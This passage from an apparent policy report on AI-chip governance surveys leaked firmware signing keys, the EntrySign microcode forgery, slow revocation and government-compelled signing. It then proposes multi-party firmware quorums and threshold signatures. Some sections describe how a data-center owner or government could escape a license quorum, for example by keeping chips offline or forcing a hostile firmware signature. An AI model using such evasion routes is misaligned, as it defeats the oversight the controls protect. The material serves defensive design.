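A leaked key can also harm companies that didn't leak it. Firmware for Lenovo machines had leaked earlier, in September 2022, and Binarly found one of the leaked Boot Guard keys in products from Intel and Supermicro. Binarly suspected that Intel had been generating keys for manufacturers instead of letting each create its own. According to DecryptedTech's *Intel investigating MSI data breach and private code signing key theft*, Intel told a news site that MSI, not Intel, would have generated the keys in the MSI leak. Both accounts could be true, since they concern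 different leaks. Whoever generates a key, a manufacturer that shares it depends on every other company that holds it to keep it secret.

In 2025 researchers learned that Clevo, which makes laptops that other brands sell, had included Boot Guard private keys in a firmware update package, along with user manuals and internal tools. Clevo reportedly withdrew the package, but CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, wrote that the company had announced no steps to repair the machines.

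Binarly gave the name PKfail to a problem with the "platform key", the master key of UEFI Secure Boot. Whoever holds this key can change the lists that determine which programs a PC may run as it starts. American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to many PC makers, apparently put test keys in its sample code and expected its customers to replace them. Many customers shipped the test keys anyway, although some of the certificates were labeled "DO NOT TRUST". Binarly found 22 untrusted keys in almost 850 device models, including gaming laptops and server motherboards. The affected firmware dated from May 2012 to June 2024.

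AMI had shared the test keys with its business partners, so an unknown number of people could have had copies. In 2023, someone, allegedly an employee of a contract manufacturer, posted one of the private keys in a public code repository. A four-character password protected the file. The repository stayed up for at least four months, and other users' copies of it survived for about a month longer.

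A manufacturer can replace a platform key with a firmware update, because the key is stored in rewritable memory and not in fuses. After Binarly published its findings, the problem became rare in new firmware, and Matrosov and Pagani reported finding almost none in 2025. It is more common in older machines. When Binarly invited the public to upload firmware for checking, 1,380 of 13,125 images (10.5%) contained an untrusted key, and the most common was the one whose private key had leaked. People who suspected a problem may have been more likely to upload, but the share is close to what Binarly had found in its own collection.

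The industry had known about the test keys since 2016. The number of affected releases fell for a few years from 2017 and then rose again, and Binarly suggested that companies had forgotten.

When a GPU maker writes and signs its own firmware, fewer parties handle its signing keys than in the PC industry. The PC cases may therefore make the risk to NVIDIA's main signing key seem greater than it is. They are probably a better guide to the risk at smaller suppliers whose components share a board with the GPU.

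### A stolen key that signs nothing

Keystone makes hardware wallets, small devices that hold the private keys to their owners' cryptocurrency. On 26 October 2026 it announced that an intruder had broken into its website and obtained the key its wallets use to prove they are genuine. According to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026), the wallets use this key for nothing else, so the thief cannot use it to sign firmware or spend anyone's money. The thief could, however, build counterfeit wallets that pass Keystone's online authenticity test and steal from their buyers. The company has not reported any counterfeits.

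The factory writes the key into memory that accepts data only once, so Keystone cannot switch existing wallets to a new key. It plans to destroy 18,835 unsold devices. Keystone tells customers they can treat a wallet as genuine if it passes the test and arrived before 20 October, the day the company discovered the intrusion. This advice assumes that nobody had used the stolen key to make counterfeits before then, but Keystone has not said when the intruder first got in.

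Keystone's wallets were so exposed because they shared a key. In Petrie's design, each AI chip has its own attestation key, so a thief who extracted one could impersonate only that chip. If an attacker instead added false keys to the maker's record, the maker could remove them without destroying any hardware.

### Forging a signature without the key

In September 2024 Google researchers told the processor maker AMD that they could get its chips to accept code AMD had never signed. The flaw, which they called EntrySign, involved microcode, the lowest-level code in a processor, which controls how it carries out instructions. AMD can fix faults by issuing microcode patches, and its processors are supposed to accept only patches that AMD has signed.

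The fault was in the hash function that AMD's Zen processors used. A signature covers the hash of a file rather than the file itself, so if someone can construct a second file with the same hash, AMD's signature on the first is also valid for the second. The function, CMAC, was designed to let two parties who share a secret key check each other's messages. Anyone who knows the key can construct a different message with the same CMAC output.

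Every AMD processor had to contain the same key to check microcode patches, so one chip could reveal it for all the others. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the Google team's finding that AMD had used an example key from a NIST publication and kept it from the first Zen generation until at least the fourth. The team made patches that the processors accepted, as well as new public keys that passed as AMD's own.

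The attack on AMD's signing scheme worked without the company's private key, so guarding that key perfectly would not have prevented it. Extra signers would not have helped either, because if all the members of a firmware quorum sign the same weak hash, their signatures are also valid for a forged file with that hash.

Matrosov and Pagani note that malicious microcode can override any instruction, for example by making the processor's random number generator always return 4, and is very difficult to detect. AMD said it had received no reports of real attacks, according to MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025). An attacker first needs administrator rights on the machine, which gives companies some protection against outside hackers. This requirement would not protect a license check from the owner of a data center, who already has those rights.

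### Old programs with valid signatures

Microsoft signs boot programs for many other companies because most PCs ship with Microsoft's certificates installed. Many of these are "shims", small programs that start Linux. Each shim contains a certificate belonging to the company that supplied it, and uses that certificate to check the programs that run next. Linux suppliers can therefore update their software without asking Microsoft to sign each new version.

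In July 2026 the security company ESET described eleven old shims, all with valid Microsoft signatures, that could defeat Secure Boot on most PCs. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) explains that an attacker could copy one to any machine that accepted Microsoft's 2011 certificate for outside software, even if the owner had never used the product it came from. According to CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026), the products included several versions of Linux, a disk-wiping tool and software from the board that runs Finland's school-leaving exams.

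The original shim project had fixed various flaws over the years, but some companies had built products on older versions and never updated them, and Microsoft had not revoked its signatures. Each shim also approved other programs, from fewer than ten for specialized products to nearly a hundred for a well-known Linux distribution. Many of those programs had known flaws. Microsoft's one signature on a shim therefore made PCs accept many programs that Microsoft had not signed individually.

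Attackers could also use the old shims to get around newer security rules. Since version 15.3, shims have checked each program they load against a minimum version number and rejected anything older, but earlier shims do not. ESET describes how an attacker could start a PC with one of the eleven old shims and have it load a program that a newer shim would reject. An AI chip could have the same weakness if an attacker could replace the code that enforces its rollback counter with an older version. To prevent this, the version check has to take place in code or circuitry that an update cannot replace, or that runs before any replaceable code.

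Microsoft may have signed other bootloaders that let attackers bypass Secure Boot. HotHardware's *Forgotten Microsoft-Signed Bootloaders Let Hackers Bypass Secure Boot For 11 Years* points out that nobody kept a full record of what Microsoft signed before the shim project began central reviews in 2017.

### Why revocation takes so long

Microsoft's 2011 certificate for third-party software expired on 27 June 2026, but the programs that depended on it kept working. ESET explains that Secure Boot ignores the expiry date when it checks a signature. If it enforced the date, all the machines that needed those programs would have stopped booting at once.

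PCs instead keep a list of forbidden programs, usually identified by their hashes. On a typical machine the list can hold only 32 kilobytes, and the response to a single set of flaws in 2020 took up 10 of them. For a later flaw in Windows start-up programs, the U.S. Department of Defense's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* warned that there were more vulnerable programs than the list could hold. Microsoft and its partners have since added methods that use much less space by blocking every version of a program below a given number, the same principle as a chip's rollback counter.

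Administrators also have reason to be cautious, because an update to the list can stop a machine from starting. According to the Defense Department's guide, revoking old programs may make many Windows recovery discs unusable. CERT/CC advises administrators to install the new programs and certificates before forbidding the old ones, since a machine updated in the wrong order might reject both.

In *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes*, Microsoft asks customers to install an update, evaluate its effects and then enforce the revocation themselves. To avoid disruption, Microsoft did not plan to deploy these measures in enterprises itself.

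In early 2026, hackers attacked diplomatic organizations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan with BlackX, malicious software that loads before Windows. The security company Kaspersky suspects a group linked to China. After gaining administrator rights, the attackers installed an old Windows start-up program with a known flaw. Microsoft had already issued a patch, but patched computers still accepted the old program until someone completed further manual steps. According to The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026), Kaspersky's researchers think the attackers had counted on few organizations completing them.

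Even a revocation that needs no manual work has to pass through several organizations. ESET reported the eleven shims on 16 February 2026, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June, 113 days after the report and three weeks later than first planned. In another case, Microsoft blocked a set of vulnerable programs in July 2024, but the UEFI Forum, the industry body that then kept the main revocation list, did not include them. Matrosov and Pagani say that devices relying on the Forum's list lacked this protection for around six months, although the flaw was public.

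The EntrySign fix took even longer to reach users. AMD gave it to customers in December 2024, less than three months after Google's report, but each manufacturer had to add it to its own firmware and test it. In January, ASUS mentioned the flaw on a public download page before AMD had announced it. When AMD later extended the fix to its Zen 5 processors, MSI was at first the only manufacturer with an update, and only for some of its boards, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches critical Zen 5 microcode bug*.

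More than a year after the public disclosure, some machines still lacked the fix. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a computer without its manufacturer's update cannot load AMD's newer microcode because it does not recognize the new signature format. With suitable software, the computer can still load the last compatible version, from October 2025. If the manufacturer never supplies the update, the computer will miss every microcode fix AMD has issued since then.

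Chip makers can prepare for the theft of a signing key by installing spare public keys. *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys*, a guide from the embedded-chip maker Microchip, describes a device that leaves the factory with several public keys in protected memory. If a thief obtains one of the private keys, the maker marks the matching public key as revoked and signs future firmware with another private key. Nobody can add public keys later, so the maker can only do this a limited number of times. The spares are also useless if the maker keeps all the private keys in one place and a thief steals them all.

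Storage space on the device is also limited. A public key for ML-DSA-87, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, takes up 2,592 bytes, compared with 133 for an older type of key. Microchip therefore suggests storing only a short hash of each public key on the device and supplying the full key with the firmware.

NVIDIA's cards with the CEC security chip can revoke signing keys, so the company has some means of responding to a theft. But the revocation has to reach each chip before the hostile firmware does. Most of the delays on PCs come from neglect or fear of breaking something, whereas the owner of an AI chip might refuse a revocation on purpose. An owner planning to escape the license quorum could keep some chips offline so that they missed the revocation, in the hope that a key they still accepted would leak. Petrie and Aarne's proposal that every license specify a minimum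 firmware version would discourage this if that version also revoked the old key, because the chips kept offline could not use new licenses in the meantime.

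## How a chip maker could be forced to sign

Someone who cannot steal a chip maker's signing key may still be able to make the company use it. The Lapsus$ hackers tried this with threats in 2022, but governments and the company's own executives have stronger means. A government could demand firmware without the license check through a lawful order or informal pressure, and executives could order employees to sign it.

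| Route | Who receives the demand | Who can refuse | Would outsiders learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful order | The company, usually through its lawyers | A judge who must approve the order, or the company if it contests the order in court | Often, if a court handles the case in public; rarely, if the law requires secrecy |
| Informal government pressure | Senior executives | The company, if it can bear the consequences | Only if one side talks, or if investors must be told |
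| Instruction from the company's leaders | Engineers and release staff | Those employees, and any director who hears of it | Only through a whistleblower or an outside check of the firmware |

### What the FBI wanted Apple to sign

The main precedent for compelled signing is a 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI. In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Investigators had a warrant to search an iPhone that one attacker, Syed Farook, had used, but they did not know the passcode. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

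On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ordered Apple to help the FBI search a phone. The *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to disable the phone's automatic erasure, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, and remove the delays that the phone's software added between guesses.

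The order suggested that Apple do this with a signed software file. The file would contain the phone's unique identifier so that it would load only on that phone, and it would run from temporary memory without changing the installed operating system. Apple could keep the phone on its premises and give the FBI remote access. It could also propose another method, and it had five business days to object that the work was unreasonably burdensome.

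The FBI already had the phone and the warrant, but it lacked Apple's source code and signature. The U.S. Department of Justice (2016) called it "pivotal" that Apple's devices run only software Apple has signed. In a footnote, the department said Apple could, if it preferred, hand over the source code and signing key and let the FBI write the software instead.

To support that option, the department cited a 2014 appeals court decision against Lavabit, an email provider that had failed to surrender a private encryption key. The court upheld penalties for contempt, but it did not decide whether the government was entitled to the key, because Lavabit had not properly raised its objections in the lower court. A chip maker could therefore face a demand for its key as well as for a signature. A hardware security module might stop the company from handing over a copy of the key, but the company could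 still sign with it.

### The All Writs Act and Apple's objections

No statute specifically required phone makers to unlock phones, so the government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789. HackerNoon's *The All Writs Act and the San Bernardino iPhone Case* reprints a filing that quotes the Act, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions", provided the orders agree with established legal principles.

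In 1977 the Supreme Court used the Act to make a telephone company help investigators record the numbers a suspect dialed. Courts have since weighed three factors from that case: how far removed the company is from the matter, how heavy a burden the order imposes, and whether the company's help is necessary.

The Justice Department argued that all three favored the order. It said Apple was closely involved because it kept control of the phone's software long after selling the phone. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The department considered this modest for a company with more than 100,000 employees, and offered to pay. It also argued that Apple's help was necessary because nobody else could sign the software.

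Apple replied that no court had ever used the Act to make a private company build software for the government. The department called this false and pointed to a 1980 appeals court decision that upheld an order to program twelve telephone company computers to trace calls. The two cases are not very close, because tracing calls did not remove a protection that the telephone company had sold to its customers.

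Apple raised other objections in a motion quoted in iClarified's *Apple Files Motion Opposing Court Order* (2016). It called the requested software "GovtOS" and denied that the case was about one isolated iPhone. It argued that forcing engineers to write code against their company's views violated the constitutional protection of free speech, and compared this to forcing a journalist to publish false information to help catch a fugitive. It also argued that the order denied it due process and that Congress, not a court, should decide whether companies had such duties.

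The department insisted that the order covered a single phone and that courts would judge later requests on their own facts. Apple had some reason to expect more requests. Four days before Pym's order, it had written to a court in New York about others it had received while a similar case was pending.

### The New York ruling and the missing appeal

The New York case began in October 2015, when the government asked a court to order Apple to help with the phone of a suspected methamphetamine dealer. Apple had obeyed such orders before. This time, before ruling, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein asked Apple whether the work was feasible and how burdensome it would be.

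On 29 February 2016, 13 days after the California order, Orenstein (2016) refused the request. He rejected the government's view that the Act allows a court to order any help that no other law prohibits. He added that even if the Act permitted the order, the discretionary factors weighed against it. The Justice Department asked a district judge to review the decision, and told the California court that the ruling had no value there as precedent.

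No higher court settled the disagreement, because the government got what it wanted from both phones by other means. On 21 March, it asked the California court to postpone a hearing because an outside party might be able to unlock the phone. A week later it reported success, and Pym canceled her order on 29 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) refers only to the government's status report and does not discuss whether the original order was lawful.

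In the New York case, someone supplied the passcode in April. The district judge then denied the government's request as moot, since there was nothing left to decide, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*. Two magistrate judges had reached opposite results, and neither decision binds other courts.

### If the device were an AI chip

Like Apple, a chip maker controls what firmware its products accept for years after their sale, and nobody else can produce the signature. The Justice Department stressed both points in Apple's case. The burden of complying would probably be smaller than Apple's, since an engineer who knew the code might need only a few days to lower the number of signatures a license requires.

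The California court limited Apple's software to one phone so that it would not endanger other owners. On an AI chip, the same limits would help an attacker. Firmware tied to the device IDs in one data center would let that data center run its chips without the license quorum's approval, and no other customer would receive a copy to examine. If the firmware ran only from temporary memory, it would disappear at the next restart and leave the approved version in place.

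The US government would still need a legal case to attach the order to. The All Writs Act helps courts exercise powers they already have, and in both Apple disputes a court had already issued a search warrant. A warrant to search a data center would not obviously justify running its chips for the government's own purposes.

Congress could also close this route. The Justice Department accepted in its brief that when another statute specifically addresses the issue, that statute controls instead of the Act. If Congress created a license quorum by law, it could forbid any court or official to order firmware that bypasses the quorum. A quorum based on a voluntary agreement among companies would lack that protection.

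### Secret notices in Britain, Australia and China

Apple could fight the American order in public because a court had issued it in public. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, and the operator may not reveal that the notice exists without the minister's permission. The notice requires the operator to stay able to help carry out future warrants, which can include being able to remove encryption that the operator itself has applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the operator can ask for a review.

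In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had given Apple such a notice. The government wanted access to iCloud backups protected by an optional feature that prevents even Apple from reading them. Two weeks later, Apple withdrew the feature from British users. It also brought a case before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which in April rejected the government's attempt to keep even the basic facts of the case secret.

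In August, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But in October, the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new notice limited to British users. The public learned of both notices from newspapers, which suggests that secrecy rules can fail when a demand affects a famous company and millions of customers. A demand for firmware for a single data center would affect far fewer people, so it might be easier to keep secret.

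It is also unclear whether a company that only sells processors counts as a telecommunications operator under the British law. Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 covers more of the supply chain, including some makers of components and software. A technical assistance notice requires a company to use an ability it already has. A technical capability notice can require it to build a new one, and needs the approval of both the attorney general and the communications minister. Disclosing either notice without authority is a crime.

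The Australian law forbids notices that would require a "systemic weakness", which it defines as one that affects a whole class of technology. The definition excludes a weakness introduced selectively into equipment connected with a particular person. Firmware that removed the license check from every chip of a given model would therefore seem to violate the ban, but firmware tied to one owner's chips might not.

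China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and security services. Both laws describe the duty in general terms, and a Chinese chip maker would have little chance of contesting a demand in a court independent of the state. This matters for any license quorum that includes China, because companies such as Huawei would have to sign the firmware for China's own AI chips.

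In all these countries, the government with power over the signer may be the one the license quorum is supposed to restrain. Placing signers in several countries would reduce that government's power over them, and a public log of firmware releases would make it harder to carry out a secret order unnoticed.

### What Washington can offer and withhold

A government may not need a legal power to compel signatures if it can punish a company for refusing. For American chip makers, export controls are probably the strongest threat. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get a license for particular exports. The department does not have to publish the letter or invite comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used such letters fairly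 regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

NVIDIA received such a letter in 2025, as HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) mentions. The letter, dated 9 April, concerned the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. Six days later, the company told investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion. The public learned of the letter quickly because American securities law requires companies to disclose events that matter to their investors. A private threat to send a letter might never appear in a filing, particularly if the company complied.

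The department can also relax its restrictions in return for concessions. In August 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licenses. Officials could ask for other concessions in the same way.

The government has also become a shareholder in Intel. On 7 August 2025, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan kept his job, and fifteen days later Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about 10%, paid for largely with grants the company was already due to receive. The stake gives little formal control over what Intel signs, because the government has no board seat and votes with the board on most matters. Trump's demand and the deal that followed are better evidence of the government's influence.

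Government purchasing is a third way to apply pressure. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using models from the AI company Anthropic after it refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, the Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never applied to an American company. Losing federal sales would probably hurt NVIDIA less, since it sells mostly to cloud and AI companies, unless the government also told its contractors to avoid NVIDIA's products.

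### How quickly Anthropic complied

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

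The two sides disagreed about why this was necessary. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could help users build cyberweapons, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The legal basis could also be disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two grounds in the letter: a power to control emerging technologies, and the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. The department had never treated access to an AI model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export.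 An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

Anthropic obeyed without waiting for a court. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, and it lifted the controls about three weeks after the letter. Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards by then (*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

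This differed from compelled signing because the department required Anthropic to restrict a service, which the company could do by switching it off. A chip maker ordered to sign hostile firmware would have to write, test and release something, which would give its engineers more opportunities to object. In the Apple case, the phone also stayed locked while the company argued, and the government gave up after 41 days without Apple's help. Anthropic, however, would have risked penalties for every day that it kept serving foreign users.

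The episode shows how quickly a company may give way when the government can restrict its main business. A chip maker could face the same choice if officials made its export licenses depend on a signature. The demand would probably be unlawful, but the company would have to decide whether to lose billions of dollars while proving that in court.

Government pressure can also work without an order. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The government approved a wider release in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only, since the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

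The public knew about the request because OpenAI disclosed it. The rules behind it were harder to discover because the administration had finished its framework for reviewing new models but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it. A chip maker might be much less willing than OpenAI to reveal a request, because customers would stop trusting its firmware.

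### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

Foreign buyers of American chips already worry about this kind of pressure. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and NVIDIA denied that its chips had one.

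NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., gave a longer answer in a company blog post on 5 August, "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He was replying as much to Washington as to Beijing. He argued that a permanent way to disable a chip would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while keeping a way for officials to listen in. Researchers found flaws in it, and many people refused to trust a device with a built-in government key.

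Reber also rejected the comparison with phones that their owners can locate or erase remotely. Owners choose to use those features and control them, he argued, while someone else would control a kill switch in a GPU. He expected such controls to damage trust in American technology.

Supporters of hardware controls think the danger depends on the design. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to the uranium in nuclear weapons and want governments to know where the most advanced chips are. They class adding location checks through a firmware upgrade as a "tame" technical problem, meaning it has clear boundaries and a clear test of success. They consider enforcing export controls and reporting suspicious shipments much harder. They published before Reber's post and do not address his objection about misuse.

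The 2024 report on chip controls led by Onni Aarne came closer to an answer, arguing that such controls need neither secret monitoring of users nor insecure backdoors. A chip maker could publish how a license check works, so buyers would know about it before they bought the chip. Petrie's version does not need a network connection, so it would not give hackers a remote channel. A license quorum could also keep any government from blocking licenses on its own.

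These replies deal well with Reber's objection to secrecy, but less well with the single point of failure. An attack on the signers, or a dispute among them, could shut down data centers whose owners had done nothing wrong, a weakness that today's chips do not have.

NVIDIA's position also has a gap, because whoever holds its firmware-signing authority can already sign an update that would disable a chip once someone installed it. Leaving out the license check does not remove this power or reassure a foreign customer who thinks the American government could compel NVIDIA to use it. That customer would have less to fear if NVIDIA could no longer sign firmware alone, with or without a license check.

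### When the order comes from inside

Executives can make their company sign without a court or an official. They can instruct staff to add a change to the firmware, call it confidential, and tell the release team to sign it. Employees can refuse, but they risk their jobs and may not understand what the change does. For example, a request to raise a meter's limit for an important customer could look like ordinary business.

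The danger is greatest when one company both makes AI chips and uses them. Google trains its own models on chips it designs, so the same executives control a lot of computing power and the staff who sign the firmware. NVIDIA's executives would usually need a customer's help to get that much computing power.

Forethought considers leaders of AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, the people most likely to attempt a coup with advanced AI. Its warning that AI could replace people who might refuse applies to firmware signing too. Suppose that ten employees would see a hostile change, and that each has a 10% chance of refusing or warning someone. The chance that nobody does is:

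0.9^10 ≈ 35%.

If AI agents took over most of the work and only two employees saw the change, it would be:

0.9^2 = 81%.

(These figures assume that the employees decide independently. In practice, one refusal might encourage others.)

Forethought recommends that AI developers make their security robust even against senior executives, and train the AI systems they use in research to refuse to help anyone circumvent it. A chip maker could train the AI agents that write and review its firmware to refuse in the same way. But executives may control how those agents are trained, so outside signers are a stronger safeguard than the agents' refusals or a company policy.

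### Would the law stop an illegal power grab?

The law could give a chip maker a reason to refuse and time to do it. Judge Orenstein turned down a government request in an ordinary drug case, although Apple had complied with similar requests before. Laws also influence people who never go to court. An engineer who knows that an order is illegal can cite the law to colleagues, and officials who plan to live under the next government may fear prosecution.

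Before the letter to Anthropic, a separate Just Security article predicted that the courts would immediately block any attempt to require permits for new AI models without plausible authority from Congress. The letter arrived within days. Commerce cited an existing statute, and Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The controls ended through an agreement between the company and the government. The courts might eventually have ruled against the department, but the models had already been unavailable for most of June.

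A government attempting a coup could also describe its demand as a national security measure, and a judge who saw only the government's evidence might approve an order without learning the demand's real purpose. If a court ruled against it, the government could ignore the ruling, because American courts rely largely on the US Marshals to enforce their judgments, and the Marshals are part of the Justice Department. It could also dismiss officials who objected.

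Users regained access to Anthropic's models when the Commerce Department lifted its controls, but a court could not undo a firmware signature that chips had already accepted, even if it later found the signing order illegal. Legal protection therefore works best if the company can contest an order before it signs, and if the order is public enough for employees, directors and other governments to react.

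The law therefore hinders officials who still expect to be held accountable for breaking it. If a government no longer expects that, the law protects the license quorum only to the extent that the people who can sign are willing to refuse. If one company within that government's reach can sign alone, its executives may be the last people who can refuse.

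## Requiring several parties to sign firmware

A chip could require several signatures on its firmware, just as it would on its licenses. In a k-of-r firmware quorum, at least k of r named parties must sign. If the chip maker were one of five signers and the chip required three, the maker could not remove the license check on its own, even if its executives wanted to or a government ordered them to.

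### How a chip counts signatures

Petrie and Aarne give a short program for this check. Its inputs are the firmware file, a set of signatures labeled with the signers' names, a table of authorized signers and their public keys, and the required number k. The program runs as follows:

1. It computes a hash of the firmware file.
2. It starts an empty list of valid signers.
3. It takes the first signature and looks for the signer's name in the table. If the name is missing, it skips the signature.
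4. If it has already counted that signer, it skips the signature.
5. Otherwise it checks the signature against the hash and the signer's public key. If they match, it adds the signer to the list.
6. If the list now has k names, it accepts the firmware and stops. If not, it moves on to the next signature.
7. If it runs out of signatures first, it refuses the firmware.

Suppose the authorized signers are a chip maker, an American regulator, a French laboratory, a Japanese laboratory and an independent auditor, and k is 3. Someone submits a release with six signatures:

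| Signature | What the program does | Valid signers so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Counts it | 1 |
| Chip maker again | Skips the duplicate | 1 |
| A cloud company | Skips it, because the company is not in the table | 1 |
| French laboratory, on an older release | Rejects it, because it does not match this file's hash | 1 |
| American regulator | Counts it | 2 |
| Japanese laboratory | Counts it and accepts the firmware | 3 |

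Without the last signature, the program would have refused the release, because only two of the other five count.

The program checks for duplicate names but does not compare the keys. A company that got its own public keys into the table under three names could therefore satisfy the rule alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest installing the approving states' public keys in the guarantee processor when the factory assembles it, so those states would need some way to check what the factory installed.

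### What the signatures must cover

The program hashes only the firmware file. If the chip reads other information from an unsigned label, anyone can change that information without spoiling the signatures. At least three items therefore belong inside the signed data:

- **The version number.** An owner could otherwise put a high number on an old release and get it past the rollback counter.
- **The target device.** Engineers sometimes need firmware with its checks turned off for testing. If the signers approve such a version for ten chips in a laboratory, the signed data should name those ten chips. Otherwise the file would work on every chip of that model.
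- **The expiry date.** Aarne and Petrie would write a lifetime, such as three months, into the update itself. An owner could extend an unsigned date forever.

The signed data should also state its purpose, since the same parties may sign both licenses and firmware. If they used one key for both, an attacker might pass off a signature on one kind of file as approval of the other. Separate keys reduce this risk. They also let a signer keep its firmware key offline, because it needs that key far less often than its license key.

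A signature on a very short file can cover all these items. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies an open-source root of trust for data center chips. Its signers sign only a small header, which contains a hash of a table of contents. That table lists the firmware's security version number and a hash of each part of the firmware. If anyone changes one byte of the firmware, the hashes no longer match.

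### Where the chip keeps the list of signers

The system must prevent any single party from changing the list of signers, the number k or the code that counts signatures. If these are stored in a small firmware component that the chip maker can update by itself, the maker could issue a new version that replaces all five signers' keys with its own. It could then sign hostile firmware with all five keys, and the signatures would pass the chip's quorum check.

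Other components can create the same weakness if they run before the signatures are counted or can write to the memory that holds the list. On a board with firmware from several suppliers, the designers would have to check each supplier's component for this weakness.

Caliptra keeps its firmware-checking code in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. Fuses hold a 384-bit hash of the maker's list of keys, and the full list arrives with each firmware release. The chip rejects any list that does not match the hash. A list of signers could work the same way, and the hash would be the same length for fifty signers as for five.

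But even one such hash takes 384 fuses, and Petrie guessed that an existing AI chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. The first code that checks firmware on the chip would also have to change, and on many chips that code is permanent. Counting separate signatures is therefore mainly an option for new chips.

### Several signatures or one joint signature

The alternative is a threshold signature, a single ordinary-looking signature that holders of key shares can produce only when enough of them take part. The chip still stores one public key and checks one signature.

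The idea is easiest to see with Schnorr signatures, a common type whose main equation is a simple sum. The signer has a private key s and picks a fresh secret number y for each message. The main part of the signature is

z = y + c × s,

where c is a hash of the message and some public values. (All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime number.) To split the key, the parties arrange their shares so that any three of them satisfy

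s = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + λ₃s₃,

where the λ values are public numbers that depend on which three take part. Each party then picks its own secret number and computes

zᵢ = yᵢ + c × λᵢ × sᵢ.

The three results add up to a valid z for the whole key s, although no party has revealed its share and nobody has assembled the key.

The two constructions differ in several ways that matter for AI chips:

| | Separate signatures | Threshold signature |
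|---|---|---|
| Chip changes | New checking code and a protected list of signers | None, if the parties can split a key the chip already trusts |
| Signature size for 3 of 5, using ML-DSA-87 | 13,881 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| Who signed | Visible to anyone who has the file | Hidden |
| Replacing a signer | The chip needs a new list | The parties can redistribute the key without changing the chip |
| Creating the keys | Each party makes its own | The parties run a joint procedure, or trust someone to split the key |

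Size is a minor problem. Separate ML-DSA-87 signatures from the three signers, plus their public keys, would take up about 21,700 bytes. Caliptra's format already sets aside about 16,600 bytes for keys, signatures and related data.

A major advantage of threshold signatures is that they might work on chips already in use. Some schemes can split an existing private key and leave the public key unchanged, so a maker could add other signers without changing the hardware. But the maker held the whole key before the split and can't prove it has destroyed every copy. Splitting an old key would therefore protect against future thieves better than against the maker itself. Outsiders would have more reason to trust a new key the parties created jointly, because no one would ever have held all of it.

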